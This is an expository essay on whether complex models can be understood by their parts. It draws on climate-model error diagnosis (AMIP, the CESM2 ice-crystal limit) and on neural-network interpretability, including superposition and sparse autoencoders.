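AMIP led to 26 smaller projects that looked for the sources of errors, and several found some. The best-known result concerns the heat that the oceans carry away from the tropics. Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1994), in *Cloud-Radiative Effects on Implied Oceanic Energy Transports*, studied this heat transport in 15 of the models.

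These models simulated only the atmosphere, but they did calculate how much heat passed through the sea surface at each latitude. From this, a researcher can work out how much heat ocean currents would have to carry to keep the sea's temperature steady. If the ocean south of some latitude gains more heat than the global average, the surplus has to flow north. If it gains less, heat has to flow in from the north. The formula adds up the surplus from the South Pole to latitude φ:

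T(φ) = 2πa² ∫ (N − α) cos φ′ dφ′

Here T is the northward flow of heat, a is the Earth's radius, N is the net heat entering the ocean at latitude φ′, and α is the global average of N. The cosine accounts for circles of latitude getting smaller towards the poles.

Observations suggest that the oceans carry heat towards both poles, with a peak of more than a million billion watts in each hemisphere. In many of the models, the oceans in much of the Southern Hemisphere carried heat towards the equator instead. The researchers suspected clouds, because earlier work had shown that models differed widely in how clouds affected sunlight. To test this, they replaced each model's figures for the effect of clouds on sunlight with satellite measurements and repeated the calculation. In most of the models, the heat then flowed south, as observed.

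O'Loughlin counts this as a successful diagnosis. It is more than a guess, because the team identified a likely source of the error, predicted what would happen if they corrected it, and then observed that result. Many scientists concluded that clouds were the main problem.

Later work made the diagnosis less clear. In 1998 James Hack found that a newer version of one American model implied more realistic ocean heat transport than the old version, largely because a new convection scheme reduced the heat that the tropical ocean lost through evaporation. Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, examined 17 newer models. Most let too little sunlight reach the tropical ocean and had too much water evaporating from it. Gleckler corrected the sunlight in one set of calculations and the evaporation in another, and found that the implied heat transport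 might be about equally sensitive to both. He called the two effects "intimately intertwined" and thought scientists might have to separate them one model at a time. He also warned that the measurements of evaporation were much less certain than the satellite data on clouds.

The earlier test could find one real error and miss another, as an invented example shows. Suppose heat flows in the right direction only if the tropical ocean gains at least 30 watts per square metre, and the true figure is 40. A model gives 20, because its clouds block 10 watts too much sunlight and its evaporation removes 10 watts too much heat. Correcting either error raises the figure to 30 and reverses the flow. A researcher who tests only one of the two components will therefore blame that one, and will have found a real error without showing that it is the main one.

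### Comparing a few related models

If the number of unplanned differences is the problem, comparisons of a few similar models should be easier to interpret. O'Loughlin describes a study by Sengupta and Boyle (1997) of four AMIP models that all started from the same code. Three of them also had the same convection scheme, but their errors were not similar, and differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more. O'Loughlin presents the study as another success because it identified components that were probably responsible. But it also supports the holists on one point, since the same convection scheme went with different patterns of error in different models.

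Pitari and colleagues (2014) gave a clearer answer. They compared four models of what would happen if people sprayed sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Three of the models included chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles, and all three simulated a significant increase in ozone loss over Antarctica. The fourth left these reactions out, so nothing in it limited the ozone loss at high altitudes, and the polar air there cooled more than in the other three. In this case the researchers knew in advance which process was missing, and they could trace the effect of its absence through the chemistry to the temperature.

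O'Loughlin would like modellers to work this way more often. He suggests they keep an "error repertoire", a shared list of past errors, their causes and how modellers detected them. Before looking at new results, they would also write down which errors they expected. He recommends starting with three or four models and including the people who built them, although he accepts that the lessons might not apply to other models.

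Modellers can also improve a component by using knowledge from outside the model. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of low clouds over the ocean. Around 2001, scientists developed better schemes for the air near the surface, which included how clouds cool from their tops and stir the air below. At that time, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether changes in clouds would increase or reduce warming. In its sixth assessment, the panel stated with high confidence that these changes would increase warming, and O'Loughlin and colleagues attribute this progress partly to the better schemes.

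### Rerunning a single model

Someone with access to a model's code can follow Schneider's rule directly. Mayernik's *Credibility via Coupling* reports that when scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in the United States gave their model new data on emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran the model nearly 300 times with different settings and concluded that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause. This made physical sense, because cloud droplets form around aerosol particles.

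Nearly 300 runs is a lot of work, but trying every combination of components would have taken far more. The scientists could avoid that because they knew what they had changed and which processes depended on it. AMIP's organisers had results from 31 models but couldn't run such a search, because they had no way to swap parts between the models.

### An ice age that came out too cold

The most detailed case is a later version of NCAR's model, the Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2). Scientists often summarise a climate model by its climate sensitivity, the warming it eventually produces if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. CESM2 had a sensitivity of 5.6 degrees Celsius, compared with between 2.0 and 4.0 degrees for earlier versions. It reproduced the warming of the twentieth century well and matched many modern observations better than its predecessor. The climate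 might really be that sensitive, or the model might contain an error that modern observations did not reveal.

A team based mainly at NCAR tested CESM2 on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Evidence from that time suggests the Earth was about 5.6 degrees colder than just before industrialisation, with a likely range of 4.4 to 6.8 degrees. CESM2 simulated an Earth more than 11 degrees colder. To find out why, the team replaced the model's new cloud schemes one at a time with older ones, using a version with a coarser grid that needs less computing. They then tried two changes to the cloud microphysics, the code that calculates how droplets and ice crystals form, grow and fall.

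| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| CESM2, coarser grid | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All cloud schemes from the older atmosphere model | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Older turbulence scheme only | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Older ice-formation scheme only | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Older microphysics only | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| New schemes, limit on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
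| New schemes, shorter time step | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| New schemes, both changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Restoring the old turbulence scheme made almost no difference, but restoring either the old ice-formation scheme or the old microphysics brought the simulated ice age close to the evidence. The new schemes were based on better physics and gave more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean, so the team looked for a fault in the new code instead of returning to the old schemes.

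They found a limit on the number of ice crystals a cloud could contain. Programmers had put it into an earlier version of the microphysics to stop the old ice-formation scheme from producing too many crystals. When modellers replaced that scheme, they did not update the limit to allow for the new sources of ice. The new scheme could therefore add to the mass of ice in a cloud but not to the number of crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out too fast. Researchers studying Arctic clouds had noticed the same problem.

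This matters for warming because a cloud that contains ice can become brighter as it warms. Liquid droplets replace some of the ice and reflect more sunlight, which slows the warming. A cloud with too little ice has less to replace, so this effect is weaker. The team thought this was probably how the limit had made the model too sensitive.

Removing the limit lowered the sensitivity from 6.1 to 5.0 degrees, but the model then produced roughly ten times as many ice crystals over the northern mid-latitudes as observers had measured. To address this, the team shortened the microphysics time step from 600 seconds to 75. With both changes, the sensitivity fell to 4.0 degrees. The finished version also has some minor tuning and a new, simpler limit on ice crystals, and the team checked that these additions did not affect the ice-age cooling. Under a different method of calculation, the sensitivity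 is 3.9 degrees for the finished version and 5.3 for standard CESM2.

The old limit closely fits Lenhard and Winsberg's description of a kludge. It suited the model at the time it was written, and it stayed in the code after the reason for it had gone. Removing it disrupted something else, as their idea of entrenchment predicts. Yet the team found the limit, removed it and repaired the disruption. O'Loughlin and colleagues, one of whom took part in this work, cite the case as an example of component-level understanding.

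The team needed both a test of the whole model and experiments on its parts. The ice-age simulation revealed an error but not its source. The swaps narrowed the search to two schemes, and someone who knew the limit's purpose could then see that it should no longer be there.

### Why the twentieth century did not reveal the fault

The repaired model has a much lower climate sensitivity than standard CESM2, yet it reproduces the warming since 1850 about as well. Standard CESM2 probably exaggerated both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols, so that the two errors cancelled out. Many aerosols cool the Earth partly by making clouds brighter, and this effect was 1.7 watts per square metre in standard CESM2 and 1.3 in the repaired version. The ice-age simulations kept aerosol emissions at their pre-industrial level, so the extra cooling from modern pollution could not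 hide the model's excessive sensitivity.

During the development of CESM2, modellers tuned the effect of aerosols on clouds to match the temperature record of the twentieth century. The model's agreement with that record is therefore weak evidence that it represents clouds correctly. O'Loughlin adds, citing the philosopher Wendy Parker, that modellers who already know the observations may make choices that improve the fit even when they are not deliberately tuning.

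O'Loughlin describes model tuning as fairly opaque until recently, and lists papers by Mauritsen and colleagues (2012) and Hourdin and colleagues (2017) among the candid discussions of it. Technical papers also contain details of tuning. When the NCAR team moved CESM2 to a coarser grid, they had to reduce the size at which the model reclassifies cloud ice as snow, from 500 to 200 millionths of a metre. Real ice crystals do not depend on the grid, but the team needed the change so that the simulated Earth would again take in about as much energy as it gave off.

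Gates and colleagues had seen signs of something similar in AMIP. The models' errors in cloud cover were notably larger in the Southern Hemisphere than in the Northern, but their errors in the heat escaping to space were about the same in both. Gates and colleagues thought modellers had probably tuned the way clouds absorb and emit radiation. If so, a model could simulate the escaping heat correctly despite errors in its cloud cover.

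### Naming a culprit and measuring its share

Lenhard and Winsberg could accept every diagnosis described here and still deny that any of them provides analytic understanding, which requires knowing how much each component contributes. A modeller may know that clouds were the main cause of an error without knowing whether they caused 60 per cent of it or 95 per cent. Gleckler's later work shows why the size of the contribution matters, because the first successful correction may have made the clouds look more important than they were.

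The swaps in CESM2 seem to support this reply. Restoring the old ice-formation scheme lowered the sensitivity by 2.3 degrees, and restoring the old microphysics lowered it by 1.8. These add up to 4.1 degrees, but restoring all the old cloud schemes together lowered it by only 2.4. The two effects overlap, so neither figure can be one scheme's separate contribution.

The two final changes are easier to separate. Removing the limit on ice crystals lowered the sensitivity by 1.1 degrees if the team did it first, and by 0.8 if they had already shortened the time step. Both changes together lowered it by 2.1 degrees. Removing the limit therefore accounts for between 38 and 52 per cent of the total reduction, depending on how the overlap is divided. From that range, a modeller would be able to conclude that removing the limit could not solve the whole problem.

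The answer also depends on which error the modeller examines. For the ice-age cooling after 100 years, the same calculation attributes between 69 and 81 per cent of the improvement to the limit. Those simulations were still cooling, so the figures might change in longer runs. Still, a component can account for a large share of one error and a smaller share of another, so a modeller has to measure each separately.

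These percentages describe the difference between two versions of a model. Nobody knows the Earth's exact climate sensitivity, so nobody can calculate how much of the true error the team removed. The repaired model may also contain errors that cancel each other in simulations of both the twentieth century and the ice age, and neither test would reveal them.

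## Which parts of the argument carry over to neural networks

Lenhard and Winsberg's premises about interaction and tuning apply to neural networks, but their premise about entrenchment fits less well. Networks are harder to check than climate models in one respect, because nobody chooses their weights for a reason. The team that repaired CESM2 could recognise the faulty limit on ice crystals because a programmer had put it there for a known reason. However, researchers can run experiments on a network that would be impractical on a climate model.

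### Interaction, tuning and entrenchment

Like a climate model, a network with several layers does not produce its output by adding up separate results from its parts. Suppose raising a weight in an early layer increases one neuron's output from 1 to 2. The final output rises by 3 if the next weight is 3, and falls by 3 if it is −3. The change may have no effect if a later neuron outputs zero whenever its inputs add up to less than zero, which is a common design. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about a small network that predicts school grades, in which a high value of one weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

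The premise about tuning holds even more strictly for networks. A climate modeller tunes some parameters and leaves the well-established equations alone, but training adjusts every weight, and always by the same overall score. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the rule for a single weight wᵢ:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × (slope of L with respect to wᵢ)

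L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and ε is a small step size. The slope is how fast L changes as the weight wᵢ increases. It depends on the current values of all the other weights, so the change to any one weight does too.

Training can make a correct value wrong, as the earlier example of a warming and a cooling effect shows. The true values are 3.0 and −1.0, which add up to 2.0. Suppose training starts with 3.6 for the warming and the correct −1.0 for the cooling, and the loss is the square of the error in the total. The total is 0.6 too high, so the slope of the loss is 1.2 for both numbers. With a step size of 0.25, training lowers each number by 0.3, to 3.3 and −1.3. Training then stops because the total is exactly right, although the cooling value is now wrong.

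Developers train real networks on many training examples, and errors that cancel on some will show up on others. The weights also have no true values to compare them with. So the example illustrates how training spreads corrections across all the parameters, whichever ones caused the error.

A trained network may still have separable parts, even though they were tuned jointly. Stein and Raidl explain why training is hard to understand, which is a separate question from how the finished network works. Natural selection also acts on the success of whole organisms, yet biologists can still say what the heart does. Joint tuning is a reason to doubt that a network's parts will be separable, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether they are.

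Entrenchment carries over least well. Training can change any weight in a network, whereas an old formula in a climate model can be off limits. Some weights can still become hard to change. Stein and Raidl describe "saturated" neurons, whose outputs barely respond to changes in their inputs, so training alters their weights very slowly.

The order of training can also have lasting effects. In a 2009 experiment described by Stein and Raidl, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its accuracy on new images depended on whether training began with regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and on when it moved on to more varied ones. This result resembles Wimsatt's point about early stages of development, but it does not show that anything the network learned early had become hard to change. Developers also adjust networks after the main training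 to correct particular behaviours, and those corrections may be kludges in the ordinary sense.

### Parts without a specification or a theory

Climate scientists may disagree about how well a cloud scheme can be tested, but they know where it begins and ends in the code, whereas a neural network has no such boundaries. Its designers choose the number of layers largely by rules of thumb, and any specialisation among the neurons arises during training. Checking is therefore harder, because researchers have to find a component before they can test it. But a failure to make sense of single neurons doesn't prove that there are no components to find, since the working parts could be groups of neurons spread over several layers.

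A network also lacks a theory that gives each part a meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the world. In their example, a researcher uses data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, to predict a pupil's grade in mathematics from the grade in Portuguese:

mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

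Both parameters have a clear meaning. A pupil with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 should get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in mathematics. The researcher then trains a three-layer network on everything the data contain about each pupil. The average squared error on new pupils falls from 16.0 to 8.9, partly because the network has far more information. However, none of the network's weights has a clear meaning like those of the two parameters.

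Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a network represents pupils and their grades "only as a whole", and they call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise". They cite a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees. When researchers alter a unit that seems to stand for some concept, the network's predictions often do not change as expected. Dropout, a common training method, is designed to discourage units from matching single concepts, which makes networks more robust. As an exception, they mention a type of network that generates images, in which researchers have linked changes to single elements with changes to particular things in the picture.

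They propose querying the whole network instead of looking at its weights. To find out how the two grades are related, the researcher averages the network's predictions over all pupils with a given Portuguese grade, and repeats this for each grade. The result is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there are few pupils. This is what O'Loughlin and colleagues call statistical understanding, and a researcher can have it without knowing what any neuron does.

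But Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a scientist can learn about pupils from the network. They distinguish this from auditing, which studies the network itself, and they accept that an auditor may be interested in single elements. A neuron could have a definite job without standing for anything about pupils, just as the spring in a clock has a job that a clockmaker can describe but doesn't stand for an hour or a minute.

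Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a similar distinction between two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal pattern that affects what the network does, and Duede assumes networks have these. In the relational sense, a representation corresponds to some aspect of the world. A network's inputs and outputs are representations in this sense because a user reads them as quantities such as heights or points per game. Duede finds two obstacles to saying the same of the layers in between. Locally, nobody can directly see how a given unit or weight relates to the world. Globally, nobody can directly see whether the inner units and weights relate to it at all. He concludes that scientists should treat a network as a highly idealised model, one that has a real target but whose parts do not match the target's parts.

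One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy it takes to form a chemical compound. Its makers observed that the first layer grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers reflected interactions between elements. They inferred that the network had acquired essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that this inference assumes what it is supposed to show, that the layers hold chemical concepts at all. He points out that a network that recognises eagles might be relying on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs.

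He also argues that a unit's contribution is too accidental to have a fixed meaning. If every unit helps to represent everything, changing one weight alters what all the units contribute, and so does retraining the network. Stein and Raidl cite a network that, when retrained after an imperceptible change to one training image, gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images.

This is a good reason not to assume that a finding about one network holds for a nearly identical one, but a weaker reason to deny that either network has parts. Two training runs might produce networks in which different neurons do the same job, just as people at different desks can do the same job in two companies. Changing one weight could also affect almost everything slightly and one behaviour a great deal. Duede concludes that nobody has good grounds for believing in a detailed match between a network's parts and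 the world. A network could lack such a match and still have parts with describable jobs.

### What researchers can do to a network

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think a network should be easier to explain than a brain. Its makers know the architecture, the training data and the value of every weight. They can run any experiment on it and observe every consequence.

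A researcher can remove a neuron from a neural network, run the network again and repeat this thousands of times, because a network can process an input in a fraction of a second. No neuroscientist can do this with a living brain. Climate modellers can do much of it with their models, as the repair of CESM2 showed, but it takes far more computation, since simulating a hundred years of climate occupies a supercomputer. Repeated runs of a network match exactly only if the hardware and software handle rounding in the same way, and Stein and Raidl note that such details can matter. Outsiders also need access to the weights, which many companies keep private.

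Although each experiment on a neural network takes little compute, researchers can't test every combination of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons, which is small by current standards, has more possible combinations of neurons to remove than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore need good guesses about which neurons belong together.

Kästner and Crook take a method for making such guesses from biology. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition) and assign each function to a part of the system (localisation). They may then try recomposition, building a version from the parts they have described and checking whether it behaves like the original. Researchers at OpenAI applied all three steps to curve detection in an image-recognition network, and a substitute whose weights they set by hand responded much like the trained original.

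This partly answers the complaint that a neuron has no specification. The hand-built substitute has one, since its makers gave each weight a purpose, and they can compare it directly with the trained part instead of relying on the network's overall score. However, the curve detectors are one small part of one network. Kästner and Crook call the case a "proof of principle" and concede that such research takes a lot of time, skill and money.

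In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) defends the same approach and asks whether a network counts as a mechanism. Strictly speaking, a network is a set of mathematical operations, and a complete mechanistic explanation would have to include the physical machine that carries them out. Rabiza answers that researchers can offer a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the hardware, and that this is usually enough to explain why a network reached a decision.

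The philosopher Kathleen Creel raises a more serious objection. She doubts that a map of a network's parts would help anyone when the parts are "tiny, simple, and numerous". Rabiza replies that researchers need not use neurons as their units. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, described the activity of 512 neurons using more than 4,000 patterns, which people found easier to interpret. This partly answers the complaint that the parts are too simple to mean anything, but it makes the map larger. On the problem of size, Kästner and Crook answer that similar patterns recur within a network, and that an explanation need not go down to each of the 175 billion parameters in a model such as GPT-3. How much this helps depends on how much of the network's behaviour the recurring patterns explain.

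### Parts whose job depends on the context

Holists often argue that if a part's role changes with its surroundings, nobody can break the system down into parts. Burnston thinks this inference is invalid. In *Getting over Atomism*, he says the argument works only against "atomism", his name for the view that scientists should be able to say what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system.

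Burnston's main subject is the brain. Neuroscientists have generally described MT, an area of the visual cortex, as representing motion. Later experiments showed that it also represents depth, and that 94 per cent of its cells respond to both. Atomism therefore fails for MT, but a neuroscientist can still say what MT does in a given situation and distinguish it from other areas whose roles vary in other ways. Burnston calls this "contextualist" decomposition. He also describes how the brain might switch between roles. The same burst of firing can carry different information depending on how it lines up with background electrical rhythms, much as a radio separates stations by frequency.

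On this view, the unit that responds to cats, cars and bees may have a different but describable function in each kind of image. Describing those functions would be enough for component-level understanding, but not for analytic understanding, which requires knowing how much each part contributes to the result.

People often want to validate a network so that they can predict what it will do in new situations, and a contextual description is less useful for that. Burnston accepts that scientists have to keep revising such descriptions as they study new contexts, and he does not claim that every system can be decomposed. If a neuron's role changed with almost every input, a list of its roles would be nearly as long as the list of inputs and would explain nothing. The usefulness of contextual descriptions for networks therefore depends largely on how many contexts there are and whether researchers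 can recognise them in advance.

Researchers could also build networks that are easier to study, as Kästner and Crook suggest. O'Loughlin and colleagues want climate scientists to design theirs for component-level understanding from the start. The objections of Freiesleben and colleagues don't rule this out, because they apply to networks whose training does nothing to make the parts meaningful.

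### Neural networks in place of cloud schemes

Some climate models now contain neural networks. In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, Kawamleh (2021) examines attempts to replace convection and cloud schemes with networks, and argues that this makes a model's predictions less reliable.

A traditional scheme depends on an assumed physical link between large-scale conditions and the small-scale processes it approximates. One common assumption was that tall clouds form only in unstable air. In 1979 Thompson and colleagues reported observations in which instability was lower where convection was stronger, which reduced confidence in models that relied on the assumption. Scientists could check this assumption by observing the atmosphere, without running a climate model. A neural network contains no stated assumption that they could check this way.

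Kawamleh's main case is a 2018 study by Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine. They started with an accurate but very slow climate model that ran a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each grid column. They trained a nine-layer network on about a year of its output, some 140 million samples, and used the network in place of a climate model's usual scheme. The combined model reproduced the average climate and its variability well. It also ran stably when the researchers raised sea-surface temperatures by up to 3 degrees, but at 4 degrees the belt of heavy rain near the equator became indistinct and large temperature errors appeared high in the atmosphere.

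Kawamleh lists three other studies, published between 2018 and 2020, in which machine learning also failed to generalise beyond its training data. She attributes this to the networks matching patterns in their data without representing the processes behind them. Scientists can then judge a network only by how well it fits, and training makes a good fit likely whether or not the network will work in a different climate. The detailed cloud simulation also had tuned parameters, for turbulence and cloud droplets, so a network trained on it could inherit errors that happen to cancel.

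The failures are real, but they don't prove that the explanation is correct. CESM2 had cloud schemes based on physics, and its simulation of the ice age was still badly wrong. The physics did help researchers repair the model, because they could work out that the ice crystals in its clouds were growing too large and why. The four studies are also a small sample. One of them tested networks on simplified equations, not on clouds, and none can show how later networks perform, some of which have physical constraints built in.

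The case also shows that a network can be a well-defined module of a larger model even if nobody can say what any of its neurons do. Scientists can test the cloud network without the rest of the climate model by giving it the same inputs as the detailed simulation and comparing the outputs.

### Trusting a network without explaining it

Explaining a network by its parts and having good grounds to rely on it are separate matters. A mechanic may be able to explain exactly why a car is unsafe, and most people rely on cars they could not explain. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) separates the two by comparing simulations of black holes with uses of machine learning in astronomy.

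The simulations model hot gas around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Scientists working with the Event Horizon Telescope compared them with 11 facts drawn from observations, and none of the standard models matched all 11. Two models matched the nine facts that don't concern how the source varies over time, and did so in every version of the simulation. Six experimental models matched all 11 at first, but each failed on at least one when the scientists ran it for longer.

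Nobody could tell whether the physics in the simulations was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder describe this as "a kind of holist challenge". Physicists had based the simulations on established theory and used no machine learning. So the lack of a theory behind each part cannot be the only reason people fail to locate errors in complex models.

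Their example of a trustworthy black box is a search for asteroid trails in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers identified 1,488 trails in the images, and researchers used these to train a neural network. The network then picked out 2,487 new possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Some of its picks were wrong or doubtful, but the scientists could check each one by eye, so they did not need to know how the network worked.

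Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for relying on a method whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable cases, and users should keep track of any bias that their own choices introduce. Users should also test the method where results are already well established. Outside those areas, they should check that it agrees with independent methods. In one cosmology study, a machine-learning model could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations than the one used to train it.

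The cloud network met these conditions in today's climate but not in a much warmer one. The researchers found its failure at 4 degrees by running it in warmer conditions, without looking inside it. But nobody has measurements of a future climate, so passing such a test would have shown only that the network agreed with another simulation.

These conditions are harder to meet for a system that people use for many purposes. Kästner and Crook argue that there are often too many possible inputs for testers to cover. Their example is CLIP, a network from OpenAI that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name,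 which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. Someone testing only the outputs could have found the same weakness by trying written labels, but would have needed a reason to try them.

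## Whether trained networks contain parts that can be described on their own

CLIP's neurons for pictures and written names helped researchers explain a mistake because people could describe what those neurons did. To check a whole network by its parts, researchers would need similar descriptions for much of what the network does. Single neurons are the obvious candidates because anyone with the weights can find one and switch it off, but for years many specialists thought neurons were the wrong units to study. Some of them changed their minds in late 2026, which others think was a mistake.

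### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To describe a neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs that make it respond most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. Often they found no common feature. One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

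Neurons in language models looked even harder to describe on their own. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had neurons from a small language model rated on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures come from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project.

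Polysemantic neurons make it harder to check a network part by part. A tester who believed that a neuron detected cats might try it on a thousand pictures of cats and other animals, find that it worked well, and never learn that it also affected how the network classified cars.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They did not think every neuron was polysemantic, since many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, such as its curve detectors, clearly match single features.

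Two neurons are enough to show how it could work. Suppose they have to keep track of three features: whether a text contains Hebrew, legal language or DNA sequences. The outputs of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a plane, and each feature can have its own arrow from the centre, at 120 degrees to the other two:

Hebrew = (1, 0)
Legal language = (−0.5, 0.87)
DNA = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text contains two of the features, the network adds their arrows together. A later layer reads off a feature by multiplying each neuron's output by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the two results.

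| Text contains | Neuron outputs | Hebrew reading | Legal reading | DNA reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal language | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hebrew and legal language | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference, which arises because the arrows are not at right angles. Interference is harmless when a text has only one of the features, because a later neuron that outputs zero for negative sums removes it. When a text has two, each reading is half what it should be. When it has all three, the arrows cancel, and the later layer receives the same input as it would from a text with none of them.

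Packing features this way works less well the more often they occur together. If each feature appears independently in one text in 100, only about 1 per cent of the texts with any of the features have more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, the figure is 57 per cent. A network should therefore gain most from superposition when its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for far more arrows that are nearly at right angles to one another.

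Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, since each one's output changes with at least two features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against equating the two. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one possible cause. Suppose there are only two features, with arrows at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the arrows are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and the network represents no more features than it has neurons.

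If superposition is the right explanation, a network may still have parts that people can describe. These parts would be directions in the space of neuron outputs, and researchers would have to find them before testing them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, also writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, used an approach called dictionary learning to look for such directions. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. The procedure has five steps:

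1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the outputs of one layer, as a list of numbers x, for each word or word fragment.
2. An encoder turns x into a longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₘ. It calculates a weighted sum for each feature and replaces any negative result with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from these strengths. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and the rebuilt version is x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where c is a constant.
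4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make the loss as small as possible.
5. People, or another language model, read the texts on which each feature is strongest and give the feature a label.

The standard loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. They usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

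The example with three arrows shows why the penalty is needed. The point (1, 0) could come from Hebrew at strength 1. But the three arrows cancel when they are equally strong, so Hebrew at 1.5 with legal language and DNA at 0.5 each produces the same point. The reconstruction error is zero for both answers, so minimizing it alone would not favor either one. The penalty is λ for the first answer and 2.5λ for the second, so training with the penalty favors the first.

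The patterns with which Anthropic's researchers described 512 neurons were features of this kind.

### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists several ways sparse autoencoders go wrong. Some features never become active, and others duplicate one another. The more serious problems concern whether the features are parts of the network or partly products of the method.

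One of these is feature splitting, in which a feature that looked like a single part can divide into several when researchers give an autoencoder more features. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three more specific ones. This may be harmless, just as a map can show either a country or its provinces, but it means the number of parts depends on a setting the researcher chose.

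Feature absorption is a worse problem for testing a part, and the loss encourages it. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles. For the word "short", both features should be active at strength 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. An autoencoder can instead learn a single direction for "short", halfway between the two, and use it at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and this adds only 1.41λ. The feature that seemed to mean "begins with S" is then inactive on "short". David Chanin and colleagues described failures of this kind in 2024. A tester could confirm the feature's label on hundreds of words and still not know where the exceptions were.

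An autoencoder's results also depend on the random starting values of its weights, which a number called the seed determines. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, using the same data but different seeds. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. If the features were simply the network's own parts, the seed should matter much less.

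An autoencoder also fails to rebuild part of x. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's own activity with the rebuilt version, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out a good deal that GPT-4 was using.

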